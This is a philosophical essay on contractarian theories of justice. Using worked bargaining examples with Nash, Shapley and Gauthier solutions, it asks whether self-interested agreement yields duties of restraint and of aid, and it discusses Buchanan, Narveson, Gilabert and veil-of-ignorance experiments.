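Weak also needs the two rules to be decided together. *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011) describes a "package deal" procedure, in which each offer covers every issue and the other party must accept or reject all of it. Each party can then concede on one issue in return for a concession on another. If Strong can insist on a separate vote on each rule, the outcome is again (6, 28).

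The order in which issues are negotiated also matters. Busch and Horstmann (1999), in *The Game of Negotiations*, found that when agreements take effect as soon as the parties reach them, negotiators settle easy issues first and hard ones later. Restraint is presumably the easy issue, since both parties gain from it. Once an agreement on restraint is in force, Weak has nothing left to withhold when the parties negotiate aid.

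Laboratory evidence supports the general point about bundling. In Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler's *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (2023), participants had to discover both a price and which issues to include in the deal. Reaching beneficial agreements depended critically on whether they could negotiate over bundles of issues. They were bargaining over trades, not moral rules, so the experiment shows how bundling helps a negotiation succeed, but not whether anyone is entitled to bundling.

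Strong might control the agenda, as powerful parties often do. If it does not, the parties must agree on a procedure, which means choosing between the same two outcomes as before. A joint vote gives (5.8, 31.98) and separate votes give (6, 28), so both division rules favor the joint vote.

Narveson could object that Weak has no right to demand help in exchange for peace. Saying "help me or I will attack you" is extortion, and we don't normally think that extortion creates duties. But a contractarian has trouble making this objection before there is an agreement. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, explains that, for those who derive justice from bargaining, conditions without agreed principles are neither just nor unjust. Nobody yet has a duty of restraint, so Weak violates no duty by withholding restraint. If Narveson rules out the threat in advance, he assumes the duty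 of restraint instead of deriving it, and he needs a separate argument for why the parties must vote on each rule by itself.

### A third person who adds nothing

Weak has something that Strong wants. Someone with nothing to offer or withhold is in a much worse position. Suppose two producers can make 10 together, neither can make anything alone, and a third person adds nothing to what any group produces.

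One way to divide the 10 is the Shapley value, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, which gives each person a share based on what they add. To calculate it, we take every order in which the three people could arrive one at a time and average how much each person's arrival increases output. A producer adds 10 if the other producer is already there, and nothing otherwise. The other producer is there first in half of the six orders, so each producer's share is 5. The third person never adds any output, so their share is 0.

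The third person also gets nothing in the core, which is the set of divisions that no group could improve on by leaving and working alone. If the third person received even 1, the producers would have only 9 between them, and they could leave and share 10. The producers therefore get the whole 10 in every core division, though the split may favor either of them.

The result is different in a three-way Nash bargain, where all three must consent before anyone gets anything. The product of their gains is then largest when each receives 10/3, or about 3.33. Rasmusen notes that Nash's conditions extend to any number of players and lead to an equal split.

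Applying each rule to both situations shows that Nash's solution is not simply better for people who cannot contribute.

| The third person's share | Producers can go ahead without the third | All three must consent |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0 | 3.33 |
| Core | 0 | Anything from 0 to 10 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 0 | 3.33 |

In the first column, the Nash bargain is between the two producers, who split the 10 equally. In the second column, no group smaller than all three can produce anything, so the last person to join always adds the full 10, and the Shapley value gives each person a third. Under either rule, the right to refuse raises the third person's share from 0 to 3.33.

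Gauthier's rule gives the same pair of answers, depending on what the third person may initially claim. If the third person may claim all 10, equal concessions give each person 3.33. If people may claim only gains they help to produce, the third person can claim 0 and gets 0. Strong can't get peace without Weak's consent, so Weak has a veto without being granted one. But the producers can get their 10 without the third person, who has a veto only if someone decides that everyone affected should take part in the bargaining.

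### Objections to letting power set the shares

Rawls denied that the result of such a bargain could count as justice. He argued that people accept principles of justice to avoid settling disputes by force and cunning, so a principle that rewards the capacity to intimidate defeats that purpose. Stark illustrates his view with Marty and Mary, who can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it. Marty is desperate for some of the money, Mary hardly cares, and she holds out for $75. Both are better off with this division than with nothing, but for Rawls it is unjust because it reflects Mary's bargaining strength. In a passage from *Justice as Fairness* quoted in Otsuka's *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (2025), Rawls adds that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that accumulate in any society over time.

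These advantages can be large. In a 1954 lecture, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite discussed two men, Luke and Matthew, who compete for shares of a limited resource. Conflict is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Nash's solution gives Matthew 13/14 of the resource and Luke 1/14. Braithwaite preferred a different rule, but it still gave Matthew 16/23.

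Rawls's objection also applies to the package. Weak receives aid because it can do damage, so if two people need help equally and only one is dangerous, only that one gets it. People in need would also have a reason to make themselves more dangerous. A contractarian might reply that the poor have won concessions this way in the past, which may be true, but it explains why Strong gives aid without showing that Strong owes any.

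A better reply is that terms which ignore power will not last. If fairness required Strong to give help that lowered its expected payoff by more than 6, Strong would do better with no agreement, and an appeal to its interests could not persuade it to rejoin. Rawls's veil of ignorance avoids the problem, but contractarians want an argument that can also persuade people who know how strong they are.

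This reply is sound, but it justifies only the requirement that Strong gain something. An agreement that left Strong with 1 would meet that requirement just as well as one that left it with 5.8. Choosing a point within the range depends on the further conditions, especially symmetry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a dispute over whether contractarians may assume symmetry. John Thrasher argues that it is a substantive constraint they are not entitled to assume, while Johanna Thoma has defended such assumptions. If Thrasher is right, bargaining excludes some agreements but does not select one, and the case for including aid is only that self-interested parties could agree to it.

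The division rules also take no account of how much anyone needs the gains. Because of scale invariance, multiplying Weak's payoffs by a hundred would not change the choice between restraint alone and the package, even if the larger figures meant that Weak's life was at stake. A rule that took need into account would have to compare one person's utility with another's, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers think such comparisons bring in moral judgments, which contractarians try to avoid. Moehler has proposed a version of Nash's solution that guarantees each party a minimum payoff. This would protect a party like Weak against a very poor bargain, but anyone the others can leave out of the agreement would not receive the minimum either.

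## What each party would have without an agreement

The figures for Strong and Weak so far measure gains from a no-agreement point at which each keeps attacking the other. Strong stood to gain 6 from restraint only because Weak's attacks were hurting it. A different no-agreement point would change how much Strong gains from restraint, and therefore what Weak can ask for in return. Contractarians disagree about where this point lies, and for duties of aid that disagreement probably matters more than the choice between Nash's rule and Gauthier's.

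### The outcome of conflict

For Hobbes the alternative to agreement is war, and a promise made to escape death in war still counts as a promise. Meadowcroft (2023), in *Exchanges with and without the sword*, notes that Hobbes, Grotius and Locke all held that prisoners of war who accepted slavery to avoid execution had agreed to their position.

The American economist James Buchanan gave this idea a modern form in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). In the chapter "Constitutional Contract", he tries to derive law from the self-interest of people who may be very unequal, because a theory that assumes equality could be refuted by the facts. He imagines two people on an island without law. Each divides his effort between producing food, guarding it and stealing the other's, and eventually settles on the mix that serves him best given what the other does. Buchanan calls the result the *natural distribution*,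 a term he took from Winston Bush. Neither person has a right to anything at this point, but each can predict fairly well what he will end up with, which gives them a starting point for bargaining.

Their first contract is a disarmament agreement, in which each agrees to spend less on guarding and stealing if the other does the same. This creates a limited duty of restraint, since neither has to accept that the other has a right to the food he holds.

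Buchanan concludes that some redistribution may have to take place before people will respect one another's property. Someone who produces little and steals well may live better under anarchy than he could by his own work, so he will refuse a simple ban on theft. His more productive neighbor can get him to agree by first giving him some goods or land. Buchanan gives no special standing to the arrangement in which each person keeps what he produces, which philosophers in Locke's tradition treat as the natural terms of peace.

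Bargaining can therefore produce a duty to give when the alternative to agreement is conflict. But the duty is owed to whoever would do well out of conflict, whether or not they are in need.

Where the difference in power is large enough, the strong could kill the weak. Buchanan thinks the strong might prefer to let the weak work and then seize what they produce. The disarmament agreement could then resemble a slave contract, in which the weak work for the strong and keep something above bare subsistence. Both sides gain by the standard of mutual advantage, because both devote fewer resources to fighting.

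The political theorist Carole Pateman concluded that without prior equality the social contract creates a society of masters and slaves. Buchanan largely agreed that this would happen. As Meadowcroft stresses, Buchanan was explaining how oppressive institutions could arise and did not think this justified them. But he also held that any reform of established rights needs the consent of everyone who holds them. Meadowcroft and others argue that under this principle slaveowners could veto abolition unless someone paid them to accept it, as the British government did in 1833.

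### Gauthier's proviso

Gauthier rejected both Buchanan's starting point and that of the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi measured gains from the threat point, where each party carries out the threats that most strengthen its bargaining position, even if they also do it some harm. Gauthier's alternative is the *Lockean proviso*, which forbids bettering one's own position by worsening another's. The name comes from Locke's requirement that anyone who takes land or goods from nature leave "enough, and as good" for others, which Gauthier knew through Nozick's interpretation.

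For Gauthier, one person worsens another's position by leaving her worse off than she would have been in his absence. A sailor who throws a passenger overboard does this, but a sailor who passes someone already drowning does not, because she would have drowned without him there. The proviso, which applies before any bargaining begins, therefore contains a duty of restraint but no duty of aid.

The proviso does not forbid every harm. In *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent* (1992), Eric Mack discusses Gauthier's example of Columbus, who settles among people who use their land in common. His arrival puts more pressure on the land and leaves them worse off. But this Columbus is self-sufficient and gains nothing from their presence, so he has not bettered himself by worsening their position, and the proviso allows the harm.

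Gauthier's case against bargaining from the outcome of conflict rests on an example about masters and slaves, illustrated here with made-up numbers. A slave grows 12 sacks of grain a year. The master takes 10 and spends 4 of them on guards, which leaves him with 6 and the slave with 2. The master then offers to dismiss the guards and share the savings equally if the slave will go on serving. The master would then have 8 sacks and the slave 4. Each would gain 2, so the bargain is fair when measured from the outcome of conflict.

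Gauthier objects that the slaves will walk away once the chains and guards are gone. The slave in the example could farm for himself and keep all 12 sacks. He accepted 4 only because of the guards, whom the agreement removes. If the proviso first cancels what the master gained by force, the slave starts from 12 and has no reason to accept a bargain that leaves him with 4.

The proviso thus has a practical purpose as well as a moral one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar reason for ruling out force when people make a social contract: someone who agrees under threat of violence is no more secure than before, so the agreement is not secure either. Gauthier wanted people to be disposed to keep only agreements that are roughly fair, which he called "narrow compliance." Someone who would keep any agreement that is better for him than conflict gives others a reason to make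 conflict as bad as possible for him before bargaining starts. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons 1994) proposes amending the definition of narrow compliance to deal with a problem that Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman had found in it.

Buchanan answered Gauthier in 1988. He argued, as Meadowcroft reports, that the slave contract permanently preserves the advantage the master had before it, and that the slave has no independent life to go back to. "If a slave cannot survive independently, can he be said to be coerced?" he asked. He thought this was true even of someone captured against his will, because an independent life was never a real possibility with the master nearby.

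This is hard to accept as an account of what is fair, since the master himself makes independence impossible. It is more convincing as a prediction. If the master in the example can rehire the guards and recapture the slave, leaving would return the slave to 2 sacks, so he does better to stay for 4. Gauthier is right that the agreement collapses if the master has permanently given up the means of coercion. Otherwise, whether it collapses depends on how easily the master can get them back.

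Buchanan did not expect such contracts to last in all circumstances. In a later chapter of the same book, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, he suggested that people accept a set of rights within the limits of their "renegotiation expectations," and that these limits differ between communities and over time. A slave who thought he could now win better terms would have no reason to keep the old ones, but the prospect of renegotiation protects the weak only after their bargaining position has improved.

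### Never having met, or failing to agree

Gauthier compares how each party fares with how it would fare in the other's absence, and this also affects what counts as a gain from cooperation. In *Bargaining for Justice*, Hardin describes the surplus in Gauthier's theory as what people gain by cooperating beyond what they could have produced alone, without interacting. *Getting the Baseline Right* (*Dialogue*, 2016) argues that the comparison should instead be with what the parties would have if they failed to agree. People who fail to agree are still affected by each other's actions.

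The two comparisons can differ in either direction. Suppose a farmer plants a row of trees for his own use, and they also shelter his neighbor's field, raising her harvest from 3 sacks to 5. She would have 3 sacks if he had never existed, but she will have 5 if they fail to agree on some joint project, because the trees will still be there. If she is self-interested, she will compare any proposed terms with the 5 sacks she would have without an agreement, so she will reject terms that leave her with 4, even though 4 is more than she would have had in his absence.

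Now suppose that the farmer has no trees but lets waste run into the stream, which lowers her harvest. She would have 5 sacks in his absence, but she will have only 3 if they fail to agree. She has to give him something in return for clean water if the bargain starts from what she has without an agreement, but not if it starts from what she would have in his absence.

On Mack's reading of Gauthier, someone who harms a neighbor does not violate the proviso as long as the two have no dealings. Once they trade, the damage he has done improves his terms at her expense, and the proviso forbids him to profit from it. The farmer may therefore pollute the stream while he has no dealings with his neighbor, but he may not use the pollution to get a better price from her.

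The comparison with failing to agree fits self-interested bargaining better, because it describes the choice the parties actually face. But it disadvantages the weak, because unless some rule already limits what people may do when talks fail, the no-agreement point is whatever the stronger party can impose. This is again Buchanan's natural distribution. His answer about the slave uses the same baseline, since he compares the contract with life near a master who has not agreed to anything.

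### Strong and Weak from other starting points

If Strong and Weak had never met, neither would suffer or profit from attacks. They would be as well off as under the restraint rule, which leaves Strong 6 and Weak 28 better off than mutual attack does. The proviso makes this the starting point for bargaining, so only aid is left to discuss. Strong refuses to give it because aid is worth −0.2 to Strong. Weak got aid in the earlier package deal by withholding its own restraint, but it can't do that here because the proviso already holds both parties to restraint.

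Without the package, a Weak that cannot pay loses 3.98. A Weak with money does much better under the proviso than without it. If the parties split the gains from aid equally, and money is a good measure of their utility, Weak pays 2.09 for help worth 3.98 to it. If bargaining started from mutual attack instead, Weak would pay 13.09, including 11 for peace.

If the proviso is dropped and Weak is harmless, Weak's attacks neither hurt Strong nor bring Weak anything. A rule of restraint then spares Strong no losses but makes it give up the 4 it gains by attacking. Restraint is therefore worth −4 to Strong and 30 to Weak, and adding aid would lower Strong's result further, to −4.2. Strong rejects the duty not to harm for the same reason it rejected the duty to help, which is that it would give up more than it got back.

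Strong would agree not to attack for any payment above 4, which is what the attacks are worth to it. If the two split the gains equally, Weak would pay 17 for restraint alone, more than four times that amount.

| Without an agreement | Restraint is worth, to Strong | Aid is worth, to Strong | If Weak cannot pay | If Weak can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attacks the other | 6 | −0.2 | Both rules, in a joint vote | Both rules, for 13.09 |
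| Neither may attack | Already in force | −0.2 | Restraint only | Restraint, plus aid for 2.09 |
| Only Strong can do harm | −4 | −0.2 | Neither rule | Both rules, for 19.09 |

The prices in the last column assume that Weak owns something Strong can't simply take. This is doubtful when Weak is defenseless, because whatever Weak owns is presumably part of what Strong gains by attacking. The most likely exception is willing work, since a willing worker needs no guards. A harmless party with no property would then have only its labor to offer in return for peace, and Buchanan expects a contract of servitude in that situation.

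### Is the proviso part of the bargain?

Gauthier's theory protects Weak from attack before bargaining begins, so he has to explain where this protection comes from. If it comes from a moral premise, he has assumed part of what he set out to derive.

Gauthier answers that self-interest supports the proviso too. People who expect to benefit from cooperation have reason to accept the proviso, because others will not willingly cooperate with someone who has taken advantage of them. In a passage that Mack quotes, Gauthier accepts the consequence that people who cannot expect to agree and live together have no morality and no reason to observe the proviso.

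Gauthier held that fair procedures lead to an impartial outcome only from an impartial starting position, and he treated rights as the basis of agreement, not its object. Lehning concludes in *Right Constraints?* that the theory is not contractarian in the sense of grounding rights in a contract. If so, the charge that Gauthier's bargainers would agree only to leave one another alone is misplaced, because they have to do that before they can bargain. Whatever they then agree to goes further, such as a division of the gains from working together.

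Mack raises another problem, using the case of two people who could gain from a pact not to attack each other but from nothing else. If the proviso binds only people who expect to cooperate in some more positive way, nothing forbids these two from attacking each other. Elsewhere Gauthier counts such a pact as cooperation. On that view, the two have reason to ban aggression, but the ban results from their agreement, and Gauthier meant the proviso to be a condition that people accept before they can agree on anything.

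If the ban on attacks results from agreement, Weak can ask for aid in exchange for accepting it, but if the ban is a condition of agreement, Weak has to accept it first and gets nothing for doing so. Narveson makes the proviso the only rule that people may enforce. He treats the ban as a result of agreement, as Mack notes, so he still needs a reason why Weak may not demand more in return for restraint.

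The case in which Weak is harmless is a harder test of Gauthier's answer. If Strong accepted the proviso in order to sell help to Weak, it would give up the 4 it gains by attacking. Even if Weak paid the full 3.98 that help is worth to it, Strong would gain only 3.78 after subtracting what it loses by helping, so it does better to keep attacking. Weak could still pay Strong for peace, but the proviso is meant to rule out that kind of profit from force. Self-interest therefore gives Strong a reason to accept the proviso only when it can gain more from Weak's willing cooperation than from attacking it.

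Gauthier saw part of this problem. He acknowledged that people with superior technology can often violate the proviso and still get others to go along with them, and that his argument assumes an equality that differences in technology undermine. This is a large concession, because people need the proviso's protection most when they face someone much more powerful.

Some critics treat the proviso simply as a moral principle and ask what follows from it. *Liberties, Not Rights*, a critique of Gauthier and Nozick on property, argues that it does not lead to the property rights both wanted. On this view, people would have wide liberty to use physical things but few rights to stop others from interfering with that use. Even if we accept the proviso, then, it may secure less restraint than Gauthier supposed.

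Meadowcroft would repair Buchanan's theory with a different rule, a right to leave any arrangement one finds intolerable. The master could then keep the slave only by offering terms that the slave preferred to leaving. Buchanan favored opportunities for exit in practice but refused to assume a right of exit before any agreement, because he thought this would impose outside values on the parties. His refusal is consistent, but it means that a contractarian who adds nothing to self-interest must accept that some bargains will be contracts of servitude. Adding the proviso or a right of exit can exclude these contracts, but the contractarian then has to persuade the strong to accept a rule that may be against their interests.

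Neither rule does much for people whose trouble is poverty rather than violence. Mack points out that a strong and skillful person's exclusive right to his own abilities worsens the terms of trade for someone weak and unskilled, even though the stronger person has attacked nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise sees only a fine line between giving up one's rights under threat of violence and accepting a bad agreement under threat of poverty. Under the proviso, that line depends on who caused the need. Someone who must find work by nightfall to eat will go hungry without an agreement, and if no one else caused his hunger, the proviso does not improve his bargaining position.

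## Uncertainty about one's own future need

Someone who does not need help now may need it later, which gives even a self-interested person a reason to accept a rule that requires everyone to help. Strong refused the aid rule because it expected to lose 0.4 by helping Weak and to get back only 0.2. If its chance of needing help rose from 0.01 to 0.02, it would expect to get back 0.4 and break even. Above 0.02, it would vote for compulsory aid as insurance for itself, while still caring nothing for Weak.

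In this argument, Strong gives aid because it may later need aid itself, so its reason does not depend on what Weak can do to it. In the package deal, Strong gave aid in exchange for peace, so it had no reason to help a harmless Weak.

### How caution and wealth change the calculation

To see what aversion to risk does, we can treat the figures in the example as sacks of grain instead of utilities. An emergency without help then costs Strong 20 sacks, helping Weak costs it 2, and we can assume that the two never need help in the same period. Suppose also that Strong's utility rises with the logarithm of its stock, so that losing half its grain is equally bad whether it starts with 40 sacks or 400. If Strong has *w* sacks, it breaks even when its chance of needing help is

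0.2 × ln(*w* / (*w* − 2)) ÷ ln(*w* / (*w* − 20)).

| Strong's stock | Stock after an emergency without help | Break-even chance of needing help |
|---|---|---|
| 24 sacks | 4 | 0.0097 |
| 100 sacks | 80 | 0.0181 |
| 1,000 sacks | 980 | 0.0198 |

With 24 sacks, Strong accepts compulsory aid even though its chance of needing help is only 0.01, because an emergency would nearly ruin it. With 1,000 sacks, it can absorb the loss, and the threshold for accepting rises back to almost 0.02. Wealth also makes Strong less likely to need help, since a rich party can pay to resolve most emergencies. The insurance argument is therefore weakest for people who are confident of staying rich, who are also the people who could help most easily.

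Even a cautious Strong might prefer to insure with someone other than Weak. With the original utilities, two parties who each need help with probability 0.01 would gain 0.2 and lose 0.02 apiece from a pact to help each other. Strong does better in that pact than in one with Weak, who needs help twenty times as often. Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, notes that contractarians may be tempted to deny the ill and elderly special benefits because they could have saved or bought insurance. He adds that justice would at least have to require insurance companies to pay what they owe. But that requirement protects only people who could afford the premiums, and nobody sells ordinary insurance against a need that is already certain.

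Strong will want Weak in the same pool only if it is unsure which of the two it will turn out to be. The aid rule is worth −0.2 to Strong and 3.98 to Weak, so Strong gains from it if its chance of trading places with Weak is above about 4.8 percent. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock relied on this kind of uncertainty in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), arguing that people choosing a constitution can't easily predict where they will stand under it because it will last a long time.

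Suppose that each year Strong has a 1 percent chance of permanently trading places with Weak. Strong would refuse a one-year aid rule. But over ten years it can expect to spend about 5.3 percent of the time in Weak's position, so it would accept a ten-year rule that nobody could leave early.

### Kavka's guaranteed minimum and Moehler's productive state

The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* (1986) that people leaving a Hobbesian state of nature would want a government that guaranteed everyone an economic minimum. He called these people predominant egoists, which, as Moehler explains, means that self-interest is their main motive but they can still have some concern for others. Kavka also thought that when people face a possible disaster and cannot put reliable numbers on the odds, they may reasonably choose whatever is most likely to avoid it.

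A guaranteed minimum suits people who reason this way. Someone leaving a state of nature can't know how he will do in an economy that doesn't exist yet, and the guarantee protects him from destitution if he does badly. He also has reason to fear other people's destitution, because people who can't get what they need to live will fight for it, as Hobbes warned.

Hobbesian parties can agree to such a guarantee because they begin without property rights that forbid taxation. Morris (1988), in *A Hobbesian Welfare State?*, points out that if people had absolute natural rights to their lives, liberty and possessions, the only legitimate state would be a minimal one that does little more than enforce those rights. Whether the parties would agree still depends on how much they know. A party that expects to own 1,000 sacks whatever happens does not avoid a disaster by paying for the minimum, though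 it may gain some peace.

*In Defense of a Democratic Productivist Welfare State* (Moehler 2017) defends public support on different grounds. Citizens of diverse democracies disagree deeply about justice, so Moehler appeals only to general facts about human nature, to basic needs, and to the efficient use of scarce resources. The welfare state he defends aims at human flourishing, expressed as individual and collective productivity.

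This makes some aid an investment. Suppose that each time Strong helps Weak, Weak returns to work and Strong gains 1 from the trade that follows. Strong then loses 1 instead of 2 each time it helps, and it breaks even under the rule although its chance of needing help is still 0.01. If it gained more than 1 from trade, it would support the rule even if it were not cautious.

The helper gains from the investment only if the recipient can produce something the helper wants. Van Schoelandt observes that in a modern economy a few people may produce vast amounts while many can add little. But market income is a poor guide to who contributes, and Moehler stresses unpaid work such as caregiving. Strong might also agree that a healthy, educated workforce benefits everyone and still prefer that others pay for it.

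Moehler limits contractarian morality to deep and persistent conflicts, hoping to avoid the usual difficulties of deriving morality from rational choice. *Morals From Rationality Alone?* makes the more general objection that these difficulties remain, because instrumental rationality, skill in choosing means to one's ends, offers too little to derive morality from. In the case of welfare, a strong party may share everyone else's goal of lasting peace and yet have an easier way to achieve it than supporting the weak.

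### Narveson's Silver Rule

Narveson holds that people ought to help others in need, though nobody may force them to. He bases this view partly on uncertainty about the future. In "We Don't Owe Them a Thing!" (2003), he says there is "a fair chance" that each of us, even the wealthy, will need help we cannot arrange to buy. But he thinks the prospects for universal agreement on an enforceable duty to help "are poor."

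He bases the difference on what he calls the Silver Rule. Each person should consider how likely others are to be able to help him and how likely he is to be able to help them. Gilabert explains that this blocks a compulsory duty because the very rich and strong know they will rarely need help they cannot pay for and will often be able to give it. If they are self-interested, they will therefore prefer a voluntary system.

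But the Silver Rule concerns how much help people should agree to give, and has little bearing on whether anyone may enforce a duty to give it. Strong would lose the same 0.2 under an informal duty if it fulfilled that duty as faithfully as a legal one. And a duty of easy rescue passes the test even for Strong. Enforcing that duty would make it more valuable to Strong, because Strong could then count on help when it needed rescue.

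Narveson offers other reasons to keep aid voluntary. He thinks the person giving help should judge how much good it will do. He also says that charity concerts are more fun than taxes, that giving freely is more truly charitable, and that private charity works well enough to make state support unnecessary. Gilabert replies that people can pay taxes out of solidarity too, and that Western welfare states met basic needs far better than the charity that preceded them. The historical record matters more here than how enjoyable giving is, because a bargainer insuring against future need wants to know whether help will come.

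### Gilabert's dilemma

The Silver Rule assumes that bargainers know roughly how likely they are to need help. Gilabert argues that this creates a dilemma for Narveson, who needs bargainers to use this knowledge to refuse duties of aid but not duties of restraint.

Suppose first that the agents know everything about their own power. If A is rich and strong and B is too weak to affect him much, A has no evident reason to accept a rule against taking B's goods. A can threaten to seize even more of them unless B agrees to a rule that lets A seize some, as in the coercive bargains Buchanan described. Gilabert gives the example of European settlers in America, who took land from aboriginal peoples and killed them.

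Narveson could object that A's rule leaves B worse off than he is now. Gilabert argues that this objection takes the present situation for granted as the baseline, when real bargainers would compare every feasible arrangement. He notes that in *The Libertarian Idea* (1988) Narveson considered several baselines, including no interaction and a predatory state of nature, without settling on one.

Suppose the bargainers do not know who they are. Narveson himself, in criticizing egalitarians, described an impartial choice by people who did not know whether they were A or B. Gilabert extends his example to five schemes and sets the threshold for meeting basic needs at 4.5. The last column adds the average.

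| Scheme | A | B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 10 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 7.2 |

Narveson used ignorance to show that scheme 1 is better than scheme 2, but he did not need it, because scheme 2 is worse for both people. Ignorance matters in the choice between schemes 1 and 3, where one person's gain is the other's loss, so mutual advantage does not favor either scheme. Gilabert argues that someone who might turn out to be either person would choose scheme 3 and accept its compulsory taxes, because they might be destitute under scheme 1 but would at worst just meet their basic needs under scheme 3.

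Gilabert uses schemes 4 and 5 in the same way to argue for duties to the world's poor. He cites the philosopher Thomas Pogge's calculation that the global rich could end severe poverty by giving up 1.2 percent of their annual income for some years.

If the payoffs were utilities of the kind Nash used, they would already reflect how bad destitution is. Someone with an equal chance of being A or B would then be indifferent between schemes 1 and 3, since both average 5. Gilabert's argument works better if the numbers measure goods, a natural reading for food or medicine, because falling below 4.5 can then be much worse than the small difference in goods suggests. He also assumes that nothing is lost in the transfer. If B had to give up 1 for A to receive 0.5, the average in scheme 3 would fall to 4.75, and a bargainer would have to decide how large a drop in the average he would accept to avoid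 destitution.

So if bargainers know their power, Narveson may be unable to justify the duty of restraint, and if they don't, he has to accept a compulsory duty of aid. Gilabert concludes that rational bargainers would not settle on the libertarian principle in either case.

### Whether a middle position yields restraint alone

Real bargainers usually know something about their prospects, but not everything. The dilemma would fail if some intermediate amount of knowledge led them to accept a rule requiring restraint but reject one requiring aid. We can test this by letting Strong vote on each rule separately while varying its chance of trading places with Weak.

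If Weak can attack, restraint is worth 6 to Strong and 28 to Weak, so Strong accepts it whatever its chance of trading places with Weak. If Weak is harmless, restraint is worth −4 to Strong and 30 to Weak, so Strong accepts it only if that chance is above about 11.8 percent (4/34). Strong accepts aid only if the chance is above 4.8 percent, whether or not Weak can attack.

| Chance of trading places | If Weak can attack | If Weak is harmless |
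|---|---|---|
| Below 4.8 percent | Restraint only | Neither rule |
| 4.8 to 11.8 percent | Both rules | Aid only |
| Above 11.8 percent | Both rules | Both rules |

Narveson's result appears in one cell, where Weak can do real damage, Strong is nearly certain to stay strong, and the agents vote on each rule separately. A joint vote produced both rules even when Strong was sure of its position. When Weak is harmless, moderate uncertainty leads to the opposite of libertarianism, a duty to aid without a duty not to attack. Strong gives up little by insuring itself against emergencies, but it is not worried enough about becoming Weak to give up the larger gains from attacking.

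Narveson can say that the favorable cell describes the real world, because nearly everyone can injure others and be injured. This is plausible among individuals of roughly equal strength but less so between an army and a village. The settlers who took land in America, for example, seem to have had little to fear from refusing to observe a ban on violence. In any case, people's exposure to violence, rather than uncertainty, supports restraint in that cell. More uncertainty would only add a duty of aid.

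Another way to reach the middle is to hide some facts from the bargainers and reveal others. Bargainers who knew they were rich but did not know whether they could defend themselves would ban violence and refuse to pay for other people's hospitals. This is what a libertarian wants, but it requires a reason why bargainers may know their wealth and not their strength. An egalitarian could just as easily hide wealth and reveal strength. Self-interest cannot settle which facts to hide, because the strong would object to hiding strength and the rich would object to hiding wealth.

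### What people choose without knowing their place

Rawls thought people behind a veil of ignorance would make the worst-off person as well off as possible, a rule he called the difference principle. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximize average welfare. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to settle the question with experiments on students at Florida State and the universities of Manitoba, Maryland and Warsaw.

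Students in groups of five read about four rules for distributing income: maximize the lowest income, maximize the average, maximize the average subject to a guaranteed minimum, or maximize the average subject to a limit on the gap between rich and poor. They took a test to show that they understood the rules. In the basic version, each student then made four practice choices and drew a slip from a bag. The slip assigned an income class and a payment of $1 for every $10,000 of income.

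Next the group discussed the rules and tried to agree on one unanimously by secret ballot. If they agreed, the experimenters chose a distribution that fitted the rule and assigned each student to an income class at random. If they failed, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. In some later versions, the students' earnings depended on a task they knew nothing about when they chose the rule.

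Frohlich and Oppenheimer report 98 experiments. Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, about 78 percent chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed minimum. Ten groups chose to maximize average income alone, and only one chose to maximize the lowest income. In the basic version, all 14 North American groups and 9 of the 12 Polish groups chose the guaranteed minimum. The seven groups that failed to agree were all in Warsaw, where they had to vote after five minutes. The guaranteed minimum averaged about $10,300 to $11,300 at the North American universities, slightly above the assumed poverty level of $10,000, and about $19,700 in Warsaw.

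One practice problem shows why the difference principle did so badly. The distribution with the highest minimum paid the lowest class $15,000. Another paid that class $14,000 and the next class the same as before, but paid the three higher classes between $2,000 and $10,000 more. A student would have to be extremely cautious to prefer the first. The philosopher Richard Hare, whom Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote, compared the guaranteed minimum to fire insurance. People insure their houses to rule out a calamity, but that doesn't commit them to making the worst outcome as good as possible no matter what they give up.

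The students argued from both prudence and concern for others. One warned that without a minimum, crime would raise everyone's costs, and another did not want to be rich while other people were hungry. A third pointed out that nobody knew which skills the experiment would reward, and wanted a system that guaranteed them all something. The book also cites a theoretical result by Roger Howe and John Roemer, who found that moderately risk-averse people would choose a guaranteed minimum with no upper limit on incomes.

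However, caution does not explain the differences between individual students. An earlier report on the experiments, *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), compared students' attitudes to risk with their support for each rule. It found only one weak correlation (0.167). Unexpectedly, students who were more willing to take risks gave more support to maximizing the lowest income.

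Later experiments have tried to separate insurance from fairness as motives for redistribution. *In Front of and Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (2016) found that people's preferences about redistribution became more extreme as they grew more certain of their incomes. Most appeared to want insurance against bad luck. A smaller group proposed redistribution that did not fit their financial interests, but they were mainly people with the least to lose. In *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, participants preferred more equal distributions when they did not know their position. Men mostly wanted insurance, whereas women also wanted equality for its own sake.

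The preference for a minimum seems fairly robust. Wolf and Lenger (2013), in *Choosing Inequality*, found that participants accepted stark inequality if there was a strong income floor. Teng, Wang and Yang, in *Justice, What Money Can Buy*, report that earlier studies found little support for the difference principle as a rule about income. But the stakes in the original practice choices were tiny. A student who gave up $1,000 of hypothetical income lost ten cents, so these choices are weak evidence of how people would choose if they might really go hungry.

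### Whether a veil leaves any bargain

No student had a bargaining advantage, because none entered the laboratory with a claim to a particular income. Frohlich and Oppenheimer designed the experiment this way because they assumed that justice requires impartiality, and they withheld information to produce it. Their results are evidence about what people choose once someone else has made them impartial, not about whether self-interested people would agree to become impartial.

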